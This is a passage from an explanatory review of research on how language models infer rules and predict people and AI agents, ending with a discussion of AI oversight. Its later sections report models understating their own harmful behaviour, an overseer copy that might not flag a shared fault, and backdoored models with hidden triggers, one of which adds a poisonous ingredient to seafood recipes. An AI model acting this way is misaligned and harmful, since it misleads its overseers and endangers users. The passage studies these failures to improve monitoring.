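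GPT-4o started ahead of the Bayesian learners on programs and languages, probably because it had learned in training what such rules tend to look like. But it stopped improving after about ten examples, while the Bayesian learners kept improving.

The comparison favours the Bayesian learners, since their lists of candidate rules included the true one, while GPT-4o had to consider every possible rule. That could explain why they ranked higher, but not why GPT-4o gained nothing from another 90 examples. The marks for programs are a little harder to interpret, because half of them were for simplicity.

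These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Geng and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among them, showed some sign of continuing to learn from passive examples, but it was not significantly better overall.

Newer models are much better at a related task. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used ARC puzzles in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to another grid. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, solved 80.6% of 400 puzzles, compared with 59.9% for people on a single attempt. GPT-OSS-120B solved 25.0% at its low reasoning setting and 72.3% at its high one. The puzzles are public, so some may have been in the models' training data. They also typically contain only two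 to five examples each, too few to show whether a newer model would still learn from a fiftieth example.

### Choosing a query or being handed one

In the active condition, GPT-4o started with ten examples and could then run up to 50 queries. It could submit an input to see the output, or an input with a predicted output to see whether the prediction was right. Its rules now kept improving on all three kinds of system.

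To find out whether the queries produced better data or the process of making them helped, the researchers gave the same queries and answers to another run of GPT-4o, which made no queries of its own. This run did worse on all three kinds of system than the run that had chosen the queries. Llama-3.3-70B also did little or no better with GPT-4o's queries than with random examples, and did better with its own.

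Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. We would expect this because an example helps a learner choose between rules only if those rules lead to different answers for it. The kettle on a third claim helps a lot in choosing between rules B and C, but not at all in choosing between "under 50 dollars" and "under 60 dollars".

But the run that chose the queries also stopped to analyse its data after every five of them, which the passive run didn't do. The researchers separately varied what GPT-4o did at these stops, and the table shows that it matters.

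| What GPT-4o did at each stop | Score on programs | Score on languages | Score on equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.4 | 24.1 | 34.8 |
| Described its current rule | 47.6 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| Wrote its current rule in Python | 19.2 | 22.8 | 39.9 |
| Analysed the data freely | 50.8 | 34.7 | 38.0 |

Free analysis raised the scores by 3 to 11 points, so part of the advantage of choosing queries may come from the extra thinking the model does along the way. A fairer comparison would let the model stop and think just as often in the passive run.

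When GPT-4o wrote the rule in Python, its score on programs fell by more than half, even though the hidden rules were themselves programs. It may have committed to a detailed rule too early. With a model of that generation, at least, a tester would have done better to ask for an analysis first and the code last.

Queries didn't always help. When the hidden rule was the winning condition of a board game, GPT-4o did no better with its own queries than with examples it was given. For each query, it had to set up a board and propose a move, which the researchers suspect made unusual cases hard to test.

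### Overcomplication and overlooking

For each kind of system, two human experts examined 20 of GPT-4o's worst failures in the passive condition, all scoring below 2 out of 10. They called a failure overcomplication if GPT-4o had read too much into the data and written a needlessly complex rule, and overlooking if it had made too little use of the data. Of the 20 failures on programs, 17 were overcomplication. Of the 20 on equations, 16 were overlooking. Of the 20 on languages, 8 were overcomplication, 11 were overlooking and one was neither.

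In one case of overcomplication, the hidden program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o wrote that the program sorted the list and returned the third smallest number. In the first example, the list was 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 and the program returned 5, whereas the third smallest number is 51. A few lines of code testing the rule on this example would have been enough to reject it. The case also shows that the two categories overlap, because GPT-4o both added an unnecessary step and ignored data that contradicted it.

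Checking the equations against the record would have been less decisive. In one case, the true weights of four goods were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with r at 0.4. GPT-4o answered 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with r at 0.5. Its answer described these numbers as the result of testing various combinations, but contained no calculations. GPT-4o's equation still picks the right basket in five of the six comparisons that Geng and colleagues print, and the sixth is almost a tie under the true equation. A poor equation can match the results of many comparisons because each one shows only which basket won. The remedy is to fit the numbers with a standard statistical routine, which a model that can run code could do itself.

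### Programs that predict an agent's moves

In both of these cases GPT-4o proposed a single rule and apparently didn't check it properly. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, give the checking to an ordinary algorithm. Their method, ROTE, predicts what an agent will do next from a short record of its behaviour. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads the record and writes 30 Python programs, each of which might be the agent's decision rule.
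2. The algorithm runs every program on the situations in the record and compares its choices with the agent's.
3. It calculates the probability of each program from these results, and asks the language model to replace programs that fail badly.
4. It runs the programs on the agent's current situation and predicts the action with the most support, counting each program in proportion to its probability.

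The third step uses Bayes' rule, as in the refund case, with the programs as the candidate rules. Each program predicts one action for each situation. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is an allowance for error, and divides ε equally among the other actions. If there are five actions and ε is 10%, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.025. Each move that a program predicts correctly rather than incorrectly then makes the record 36 times as probable under that program.

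If one program matches nine of an agent's ten moves and another matches six, the probability of the record is 0.9⁹ × 0.025 under the first and 0.9⁶ × 0.025⁴ under the second. The ratio is 36³, or about 47,000 to 1. Even if the second program had started out a thousand times more probable, the first would now be about 47 times more probable.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so its result can be overconfident. A program that has one thing wrong, such as which way the agent turns at a wall, may mispredict three moves in a row, and the calculation counts them as three separate pieces of evidence against the program.

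Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated worlds. Construction is a small grid with coloured blocks, where an agent has six possible actions. The researchers wrote ten agents that do things like patrol the walls or carry green blocks to a corner. Partnr is a household simulator in which a robot controlled by a language model does chores, and the task is to predict which of 19 tools the robot will use next.

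ROTE beat three other methods in both worlds. One asked a language model for the agent's next action. Another, AutoToM, has a language model suggest what the agent might believe and want, then calculates which action would follow. The third, behaviour cloning, trains a neural network to imitate the agent from many examples. Each method that relies on prompting was tried with three small language models, and the table shows its best results.

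| Target | Asking directly | AutoToM | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid, several moves ahead | 34.0% | 20.2% | 52.2% |
| People in the grid, several moves ahead | 17.6% | 15.6% | 32.9% |
| Household robot, next tool | 33.3% | 5.0% | 53.7% |

Random guessing in the grid would score about 17%, so the other two methods were no better than chance at predicting people. AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which looks more like a failure to run properly than a failure to model the agent. ROTE also had several versions, which gave it more chances at a high score, but its lead is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

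In the most relevant test for a working model, the researchers moved a scripted agent to a new grid, where a program that had only memorised the agent's path would have failed. ROTE had watched the agent for 20 steps in the old grid, and it kept the same programs with the same probabilities. Its accuracy fell, but it still predicted the next ten moves better than the other methods did.

The comparison with people is less impressive than the researchers' phrase "human-level" suggests. Twenty-five people predicted an agent's next five moves, and ROTE's accuracy on scripted agents was not significantly different from theirs. With so few people, there could still be a real gap. People also saw three earlier runs of the same agent, and ROTE did not. ROTE was better at predicting repetitive routines, such as moving up and down, but people were much better at predicting agents with a goal, such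 as collecting all the pink blocks. The human behaviour in the study came from ten people acting out the ten scripts, so it was more regular than unscripted behaviour.

The three language models had only 8 to 16 billion weights, so stronger ones might well write better programs. ROTE has the models write programs that always do the same thing in the same state. It treats everything else as error, which it divides equally among the remaining actions, so it can't represent a player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 17%.

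People can read the programs and judge the ideas behind them, some of which are poor. In the grid, one summary described a patrolling agent as exploring at random. One published program for the household robot chooses the tool "Explore" whenever it is available. Such a program could predict the next tool fairly often just because the robot explores a lot, so it would be useful to compare it with a forecaster that always predicts the most common tool.

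### What the language model contributes

In ROTE, the language model only proposes rules. The algorithm compares them with the record, does the updating and makes the final forecast. ROTE's success therefore shows that small language models can often write a useful rule in 30 attempts, but not that they could pick it out themselves. Their poor results when asked directly suggest that they often couldn't.

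The starting probability of each program is the probability the language model gave its text while writing it. This favours short programs. If each piece of text has an average probability of 0.9, another 100 pieces make a program about 38,000 times less probable, which is almost as large a reduction as three more wrong moves would cause in the example above. But the language model has already read the record when it writes the program, so this is not a true prior, and the same evidence can be counted twice in favour of a program that fits well.

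Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, tested a similar division of labour more directly. Their system, LIRAS, has Gemini 2.0 Flash write a formal description of an environment and of an agent's possible goals and beliefs. A separate Bayesian program then works out which goals and beliefs best explain the agent's path, for example which food truck a student hopes to find. When Gemini did this second step too, using the same formal descriptions, its answers agreed much less with people's. This suggests that a model of that date was better at describing the possible goals and beliefs than at judging which were most likely. The comparison measured agreement with human judgments, though, so it doesn't show how well either version would predict the agent's next action.

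Even recent models may be poor at checking a log by reading it. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared language models with a search program on questions such as whether a coding agent had edited a file without running a test. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The search program was guaranteed to score 1 because its own matches defined the right answers.

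### Recovering rules from the records of people and AI agents

The researchers knew the true rules in ROTE's grid because they had written them, but for people and AI agents outside such experiments, nobody has a correct answer to compare with.

LeGris and colleagues tried to recover the rules behind wrong answers to ARC puzzles. For each wrong answer, they gave a language model the correct program for the puzzle and had it propose changes to a few lines. Ordinary software ran the altered programs and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. This worked for 49% of 7,402 human errors, after the researchers had removed near misses and other trivial mistakes. It worked for 51% to 63% of the language models' errors.

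A program that reproduces an answer may not be the rule the solver used. The researchers found a median of two different programs for each human error they could explain. They also tested the method on 148 errors they had made by altering correct programs. It found a program that reproduced the answer in all but one case, but it found the exact altered program in only about two thirds. Each program had to reproduce only one answer, which the language model had seen before writing the program. The study didn't test whether the programs could predict anything the solver did next.

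About 21% of the human errors that the method could explain came from rules that fitted some of the puzzle's examples but not others. In the puzzles with human-written solutions, 41% of these rules fitted only the first example or examples. This may be because people check a rule against the examples in order and stop too early, or because puzzle designers put the simplest examples first. Another 1.7% of the explained errors came from rules that fitted every example as well as the intended rule did but gave a different answer.

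The wrong rules also tended to be simpler than the right ones, for people and for language models. This is compatible with the overcomplicated rules that Geng and colleagues saw in GPT-4o, because the editing method can only shorten a program or leave its length unchanged, and so would miss most rules of that kind. The half of the errors that the method couldn't explain may include many of them.

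A long record of an AI agent's actions can be harder to use than a single answer, because the agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort an agent's raw steps into categories, such as looking for information or making an error. An older algorithm, Alergia, then arranges the resulting sequences in a tree and merges points after which the agent behaves similarly. This produces a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next.

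They applied this to an agent that tests computer security, with 20 runs for each of 12 tasks. The chains showed patterns that are hard to see in the raw logs. In one task, after finding the decisive clue, the agent acted on it immediately only 30% of the time. But one chain had 57 states, and 20 runs of at most 20 steps give an average of at most about seven steps per state, so many of its probabilities must be rough.

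The researchers didn't test the chains' forecasts on new runs. They did find that a small model completed 23 of 60 attempts when it got hints from the chains as it went along, compared with 1 of 60 without them. This is evidence that the chains recorded ways to succeed at the tasks, but it doesn't show whether they can predict what the original agent would do.

Oderinwale did use unseen records, but to identify which agent had produced them. A classifier that used patterns in the order of actions picked the right one of ten coding agents 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Some of the agents follow a fixed routine set by the software around the model, which makes them very easy to recognise. A classifier can also recognise an agent by its habits without being able to predict what it will do next.

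### Criteria that are hard to put into words

All these methods assume that somebody can write the rule down. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measures how often that is true for the criteria people use to judge texts. One language model labels texts by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees the labelled texts but not the criterion, and writes a rule that would produce those labels. The first model then applies the written rule to new texts, and the researchers measure how well these labels match the ones it gives under the original criterion.

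This is close to the task of inferring a labeller's decision rule, but the model must also write the rule down accurately. The study covered 1,270 criteria and 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion weights. For comparison, it included simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

For 321 criteria, the written rules already worked about as well as the ones written for the simple comparison rules. For 884, they were still improving as the models got stronger. For the remaining 65, they levelled off below that standard. Many of these 65 depend on who wrote a text or whom it is for, such as a comedian's voice or a community's private jokes. Showing 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help with the 65, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 still fell short on all of them.

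The 884 may not get there, since a score can rise and then level off. Some people may also be able to put the other 65 into words. The researchers found published studies of human agreement for 37 of them, and people agreed moderately or well on 76% of those, about 28 criteria. But people who agree about satire might still be unable to work out from 30 labels what a language model counts as satire.

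A low score may mean that the second model didn't work out the criterion, or that it learned the criterion from the examples but couldn't put it into words. To try to tell these apart, the researchers let the second model include examples in its written rule, and the results got worse. This is some evidence that the models didn't understand more than they could state. A more direct test would be to have the second model label the new texts itself, without writing a rule.

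Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the rule in one condition and to predict the outputs for new inputs in another. The two scores followed similar trends as the hidden programs got more complex, but for languages and equations the trends diverged in places. A tester who wants to know whether a model can predict a target should therefore ask for predictions as well as a rule, and shouldn't take a badly worded rule as proof that the model learned nothing.

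## Predict one particular person or AI system

Nobody can look up the rule that decides which flight a customer will book or what an unfamiliar AI agent will do next. But a language model can forecast both quite well without having learned anything about that particular customer or agent, because it has strong priors about travellers and AI agents in general. For example, most travellers like cheap flights, and most AI agents refuse to help with crimes.

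Such forecasts matter more for AI systems as other evidence about them gets scarcer. The UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

### Controls that isolate the individual

Suppose a language model has to predict whether a particular refund agent will approve each of 1,000 new requests. A tester runs this test four times, changing only the log in the prompt. The figures are invented.

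| Log in the prompt | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 50 decisions by another refund agent | 71% |
| This agent's 50 decisions, shuffled among the requests | 74% |
| This agent's 50 decisions, each with the right request | 78% |

The model gets 70% right just from what it expects of any refund agent. Another agent's log adds 1 percentage point, perhaps by showing what kinds of requests the shop receives. Only the remaining 7 points depend on having this agent's log.

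The shuffled log still shows how often this agent approves requests, but not which ones. So 3 of the 7 points come from knowing how lenient the agent is. The other 4 come from seeing which requests it approves, and only those 4 points are evidence that the model has learned some of the agent's decision rule.

Another test is to reorder the examples while keeping each decision with its request. This should make no difference if the target's rule ignores history. Tsvilodub and colleagues reordered the rounds in their flight recommendation task, where each user's preferences stay fixed, and both trained versions of Gemma-2 agreed with the ideal assistant about as often as before. If the target is a player who reacts to the previous move, reordering would destroy the evidence of that rule, and a forecaster that had been using the rule should do worse.

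The choice of the other agent matters too. If it follows the opposite rule, its log might lower accuracy to 60%, and the gap of 18 points would greatly exaggerate what the model had learned about the target. If it is last month's version of the same agent, the gap could disappear even if the model predicts the target very well. It's safer to use logs from several other agents and to report accuracy with no log as well.

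A 7-point gap should also be compared with the largest gap possible. If the agent makes some decisions at random and no forecaster could get more than 85% right, 7 points is half of the 14-point improvement possible over the score with the other agent's log. With 100 requests instead of 1,000, a 7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Inferring what a person prefers

The flight recommendation task comes from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There are 624 possible users, all equally common, so as many of them prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. Ordinary expectations about travellers therefore don't help,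 and a model can do well only by learning from the user's choices.

After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights. Random guessing would get 33% right. The Bayesian assistant in the table is a program that starts by treating all possible users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule exactly.

| Correct recommendations | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
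| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the users' true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models barely improved after the first round, though Llama 3 70B was a clear exception. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving the flights as plain numbers and extending the task to 30 rounds didn't help much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

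Training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations worked better than training on the correct answers, even though the recommendations were often wrong in the early rounds. A likely reason is that the recommendations always follow from the choices seen so far. After one round, the user's true choice often can't be inferred from the evidence, so a model trained on true choices has to learn to give answers that the evidence doesn't support.

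Training also made Gemma more sensitive to how informative the examples were. A choice between two flights that differ only in price is direct evidence of how much the user cares about price, while a choice between flights that differ in every respect is harder to interpret. The untrained model's results did not depend on how informative the user's choices were, but the results of both trained versions did, more strongly after training on the Bayesian assistant.

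The models had trained only on flights, but they also improved on other products. In a shopping task with real product descriptions, Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% after training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations. The training therefore seems to have improved how the model learns from a person's choices more generally. The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether models that reason at length would benefit.

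They then replaced the simulated users with 500 real people, who first stated their preferences and then chose flights. The untrained models now did well after a single round, but further rounds didn't improve their recommendations. The researchers attribute this to people's predictable tastes, such as a liking for cheap flights. A tester who saw only the final score would have concluded that these models had learned each person's preferences.

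The trained models improved from round to round with real people and beat the Bayesian assistant, which had been the best possible learner for the simulated users. People sometimes chose flights that didn't fit their stated preferences, but the assistant treats every choice as perfectly consistent, so one careless choice can make it rule out the right description of a person. A reference learner is optimal only for targets that behave as its designers assumed.

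### The assumption that people are rational

A language model's expectations about people can be wrong as well as too general. Suppose someone can choose between 7 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 10 dollars. The gamble's expected value, or average payoff, is 8 dollars, but many people take the 7 dollars. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, had five models predict people's choices in problems like this, using records of human choices on 9,831 of them.

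People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the option of higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before predicting a person's choice, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that option and only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Among models that reasoned in writing, the more capable ones mostly kept closer to expected value. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to human behaviour when the researchers told it that monkeys were making the choices.

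Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 comes from the format. The model gave one answer per problem, while the human data were the shares of people who chose each option. If 60% of people choose the better gamble, that gamble is the best guess for any one of them. But when the researchers asked the models for these shares directly, their answers still followed expected value nearly as closely.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models compared 47 choices between groups of items, such as sweets, and judged which choices were stronger evidence that the chooser liked one particular item. GPT-4o's ranking had a 0.97 correlation with people's ranking. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though they often don't themselves. When a model wrongly forecasts that someone will choose rationally, a human reviewer may therefore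 find the forecast convincing.

None of these prompts included the person's earlier choices, so the experiment measured the 2024 models' prior assumptions rather than their ability to learn from examples. A log showing that someone repeatedly took the safe option might have corrected the forecasts, but only if the model gave those choices more weight than its assumptions about how a sensible person chooses.

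### Predicting an unfamiliar bargaining agent

Companies have begun to let AI agents negotiate for them, and an agent on one side may have no information about the model or instructions behind the other. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests how well a predictor can forecast such an agent's decisions from 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of its earlier games. In one kind of game, two agents divide a sum of money that may shrink with each round of delay. In the other, a buyer and a seller negotiate a price. Both sides send written messages with their offers.

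The 91 target agents came from a university competition in December 2025. All ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller Flash-Lite version, but the student teams gave them different prompts, control programs and fixed rules. The predictor forecast whether an agent would accept the current offer and, in a separate task, what the agent would offer next. The predictor had no access to the agent's prompt or code.

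The researchers' method puts each decision in one row of a table. The row contains:

- the state of the game, such as the round, the current offer and earlier offers
- a few numbers that summarise the latest messages
- a marker for the agent that made the decision
- the internal activations of a small language model that has read the game so far.

The table holds up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other AI agents, along with the target's earlier games. A tabular foundation model, a neural network that predicts missing entries in a table from its complete rows, forecasts the target's next decision without retraining for each new target. The small language model isn't given the target's earlier games, so only the tabular model learns about the individual.

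For comparison, the researchers also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the current game and the target's earlier games and asked it to predict the target's next decision. The table shows the results with 16 earlier games. They scored forecasts of acceptance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted offer gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They scored forecasts of the next offer by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

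| With 16 earlier games | Direct prompting | Table without the language model's activations | Table with them (best of three models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing money: acceptance (AUC) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Agreeing a price: acceptance (AUC) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Dividing money: next offer (R²) | −0.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Agreeing a price: next offer (R²) | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Direct prompting came fairly close on acceptance but did badly on offer size. The activations improved three of the four forecasts and helped much more than the small model's own guess about whether the agent would accept. As with the probes used to read beliefs in games, this doesn't prove that the small model had computed the answer itself.

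The comparison isn't quite fair to direct prompting, because the table contained thousands of decisions by other agents and the prompt contained none. Gemini also had its extended reasoning switched off. In a small trial with five targets for each kind of game, reasoning raised its AUC from 0.79 to 0.86 for dividing money after eight games, which matched the table method, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.64 for prices after 16 games. With so few targets, either change could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the table method works than that direct prompting works poorly.

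Examples of the target agent's own games improved predictions much more for dividing money than for prices. For prices, the best table method had an AUC of 0.81 with none of the target's games and 0.85 with 16, so most of its accuracy came from general patterns in how AI agents negotiate. For dividing money, the target's games raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.83.

Even that gain may not all be specific to the target. The target was the only competition agent in the table, since the 13 others ran on other models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its 16 games therefore also contained information about how competition agents in general behave. When Shapira and colleagues removed the marker that identifies each agent, the AUC for dividing money fell from 0.83 to 0.78, but that marker distinguishes the target only from the 13 others, not from other competition agents. They did not test whether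 16 games by another competition agent would help as much, which is the comparison that the second refund agent provides in the invented example.

### Does it help to ask the system itself?

Unlike a log, an AI system can explain its decisions when asked. Researchers test an explanation's usefulness by checking whether it improves an observer's predictions of what the system will do next.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), an early large test, gave discouraging results. GPT-4 had to predict how two small models would answer yes-or-no questions on 12 safety topics, such as harmful requests and power-seeking. For each question, the prompt contained ten similar questions with the small model's answers, either alone or with explanations. These explanations included the small model's own account of its reasoning and measurements of which words had influenced its answer. On average,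 no type of explanation clearly improved predictions compared with the answers alone. Even with the ten examples, GPT-4 predicted only slightly better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) got better results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical case, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, then explains its answer. Another language model, the observer, sees the description and the answer and predicts what the first model will say about a second patient who differs in one or two features. The observer does this once without the explanation and once with it.

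The researchers measure the benefit by Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. The NSG is 100% if explanations make the observer's predictions perfect, and negative if they make the predictions worse.

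All 18 models had a positive NSG, between 11% and 37%. This was a gain of about 4 to 11 percentage points in ordinary accuracy. Random variation in the models' answers explained only part of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, the NSG was 36%, while a perfect observer could have reached 78%.

The NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 43% for diabetes diagnosis but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

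The earlier study may have found no benefit from explanations partly because ten examples of a model's answers already contained most of what the explanations could add. Mayne and colleagues gave the observer only one example. They also used much more capable models, and explanations were less useful among the smallest models in their study. Nobody has yet run the newer test with ten or fifty earlier decisions in the prompt, which would be closer to the situation of an overseer who has a log of past decisions.

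As a control much like another agent's log, the study replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma models. Across the five families, another model's explanation provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit.

The remaining difference is small but consistent, and the researchers interpret it as a sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A less striking possibility is that a model explains an answer by considering the patient afresh, without access to how it first reached that answer. It would still weigh age and blood pressure in its usual way, so its explanation would fit its later decisions slightly better than another model's would. Either way, the explanation would be equally useful to someone who only wants to predict those decisions.

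### General statements about oneself

Explaining a single decision is easier than describing one's own behaviour across many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar used nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, how often it lies under pressure, and how often an agent breaks its rules. They measured these rates in different situations and asked each model to predict its own. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

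The table shows the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across situations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer to the same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's answer about itself, with its record in other situations | 0.19 |
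| Another model's answer, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's, so the records may have helped mostly by showing how AI assistants tend to behave. When the models had the exact questions, their answers about themselves fitted their own behaviour only 0.02 better than other models' behaviour. Frontier models were not detectably better than small ones at describing themselves, although the data are consistent with a small improvement.

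The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that, given only a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic AI agent's. An overseer therefore learns little about a model from its denial that it would lie under pressure, and would probably get a less flattering estimate by asking about AI agents in general.

This agrees with the results on explanations more than the two papers' titles suggest. A model's explanations improved predictions of its decisions in similar cases, but another model's explanations worked almost as well. In both studies, most of the useful information was about what capable models have in common. Predicting from explanations was an easier task, because the observer only had to predict the model's answer in a case almost identical to one the model had just decided.

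The best forecast in the table, the average behaviour of other models, did very well where models behave alike, for instance on which school subjects they find hard. It failed on one test of agents that are supposed to follow a policy, where nearly all of the measurable variation was specific to the individual model. The average's correlation with the target's behaviour on that test was −0.09.

### When the predictor expects the target to resemble itself

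A language model can also predict another system by working out what it would itself do in the same situation. People do this with each other, and it often works. If the predictor and the refund agent would make the same decision on 85% of requests, the predictor can get 85% right without reading the log.

Some of the evidence fits this possibility. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between gambles itself, its choices followed expected value almost as closely (a correlation of 0.90) as its predictions about people did (0.94). But GPT-4o may have used the same textbook calculation for both questions rather than projecting its own choices onto people. The answers that fitted other models as well as the speaker are similarly ambiguous, because a shared idea of how AI assistants behave would produce the same result.

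A tester can get more direct evidence by recording what the predictor itself would do with each request, then checking its forecasts in the cases where its own decision differs from the target's. If those forecasts mostly match the predictor's own decisions, and a longer log doesn't change this, the predictor is probably projecting its own behavior onto the target. Supplying the log of an agent that behaves very differently from the predictor helps create such cases. None of the studies here ran this test.

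The risk is greatest when a developer uses one copy of a model to oversee another. The overseer's forecasts will look excellent because the two copies will agree on most decisions. If both have the same fault, the overseer could in principle foresee it by predicting what it would do itself. But the tendency to understate harmful behaviour would make this harder, and an overseer that treats the faulty decision as normal might not report it as a problem. If further training has changed only one copy, projection will fail wherever the two now behave differently.

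### Behaviour that the log doesn't contain

Some faults appear only in rare circumstances. Suppose the refund agent approves any request that mentions a certain delivery firm, and one request in 1,000 mentions it. A random log of 200 decisions has an 82% chance of containing no such request. The overseer would need about 3,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Without an example, even a very capable forecaster would have to rely on its prior.

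A single example might not be enough either, since it could be a random mistake. Missing every such request lowers average accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* acknowledges a similar limit. Because NSG measures average performance, a good score can't guarantee that explanations will reveal the worst cases.

Developers can also create faults with triggers that ordinary users almost never supply. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied versions of Qwen3-14B with seven such behaviours. One version answered in French when the prompt contained a particular marker. Another added a poisonous ingredient to recipes, but only those for fish and seafood. An overseer who had seen a thousand ordinary conversations and a thousand cake recipes would have had no evidence of either behaviour.

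Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a small set of added weights that makes a model describe its hidden behaviour when asked a general question about itself. Their method produced some correct reports for all seven behaviours, while an earlier method missed some entirely and consistently described the wrong behaviour instead. So this training can make self-reports more informative than the ordinary ones that Blandfort and Pawar collected. But it requires the model's weights and the data from its last stage of training, which an outside overseer usually lacks. They also found that some reports were still false, so a reported behaviour is best treated as a suggestion about which inputs to try.

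An overseer with access to a test copy could look for such triggers by varying the delivery firm, the customer's country or the wording of the request, but this works only if someone thinks to vary the right feature.

A forecaster that can't predict a rare fault can still help to catch it, because a decision that contradicts a confident forecast is worth checking. But it may also raise many false alarms. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a day and 10 of them trigger the fault, a forecaster that is wrong about 5% of ordinary requests will raise about 500 false alarms and 10 real ones. If a better model of the agent's normal behaviour cuts the error rate to 0.5%, there will be only about 50 false alarms, and a person could check all 60 cases.
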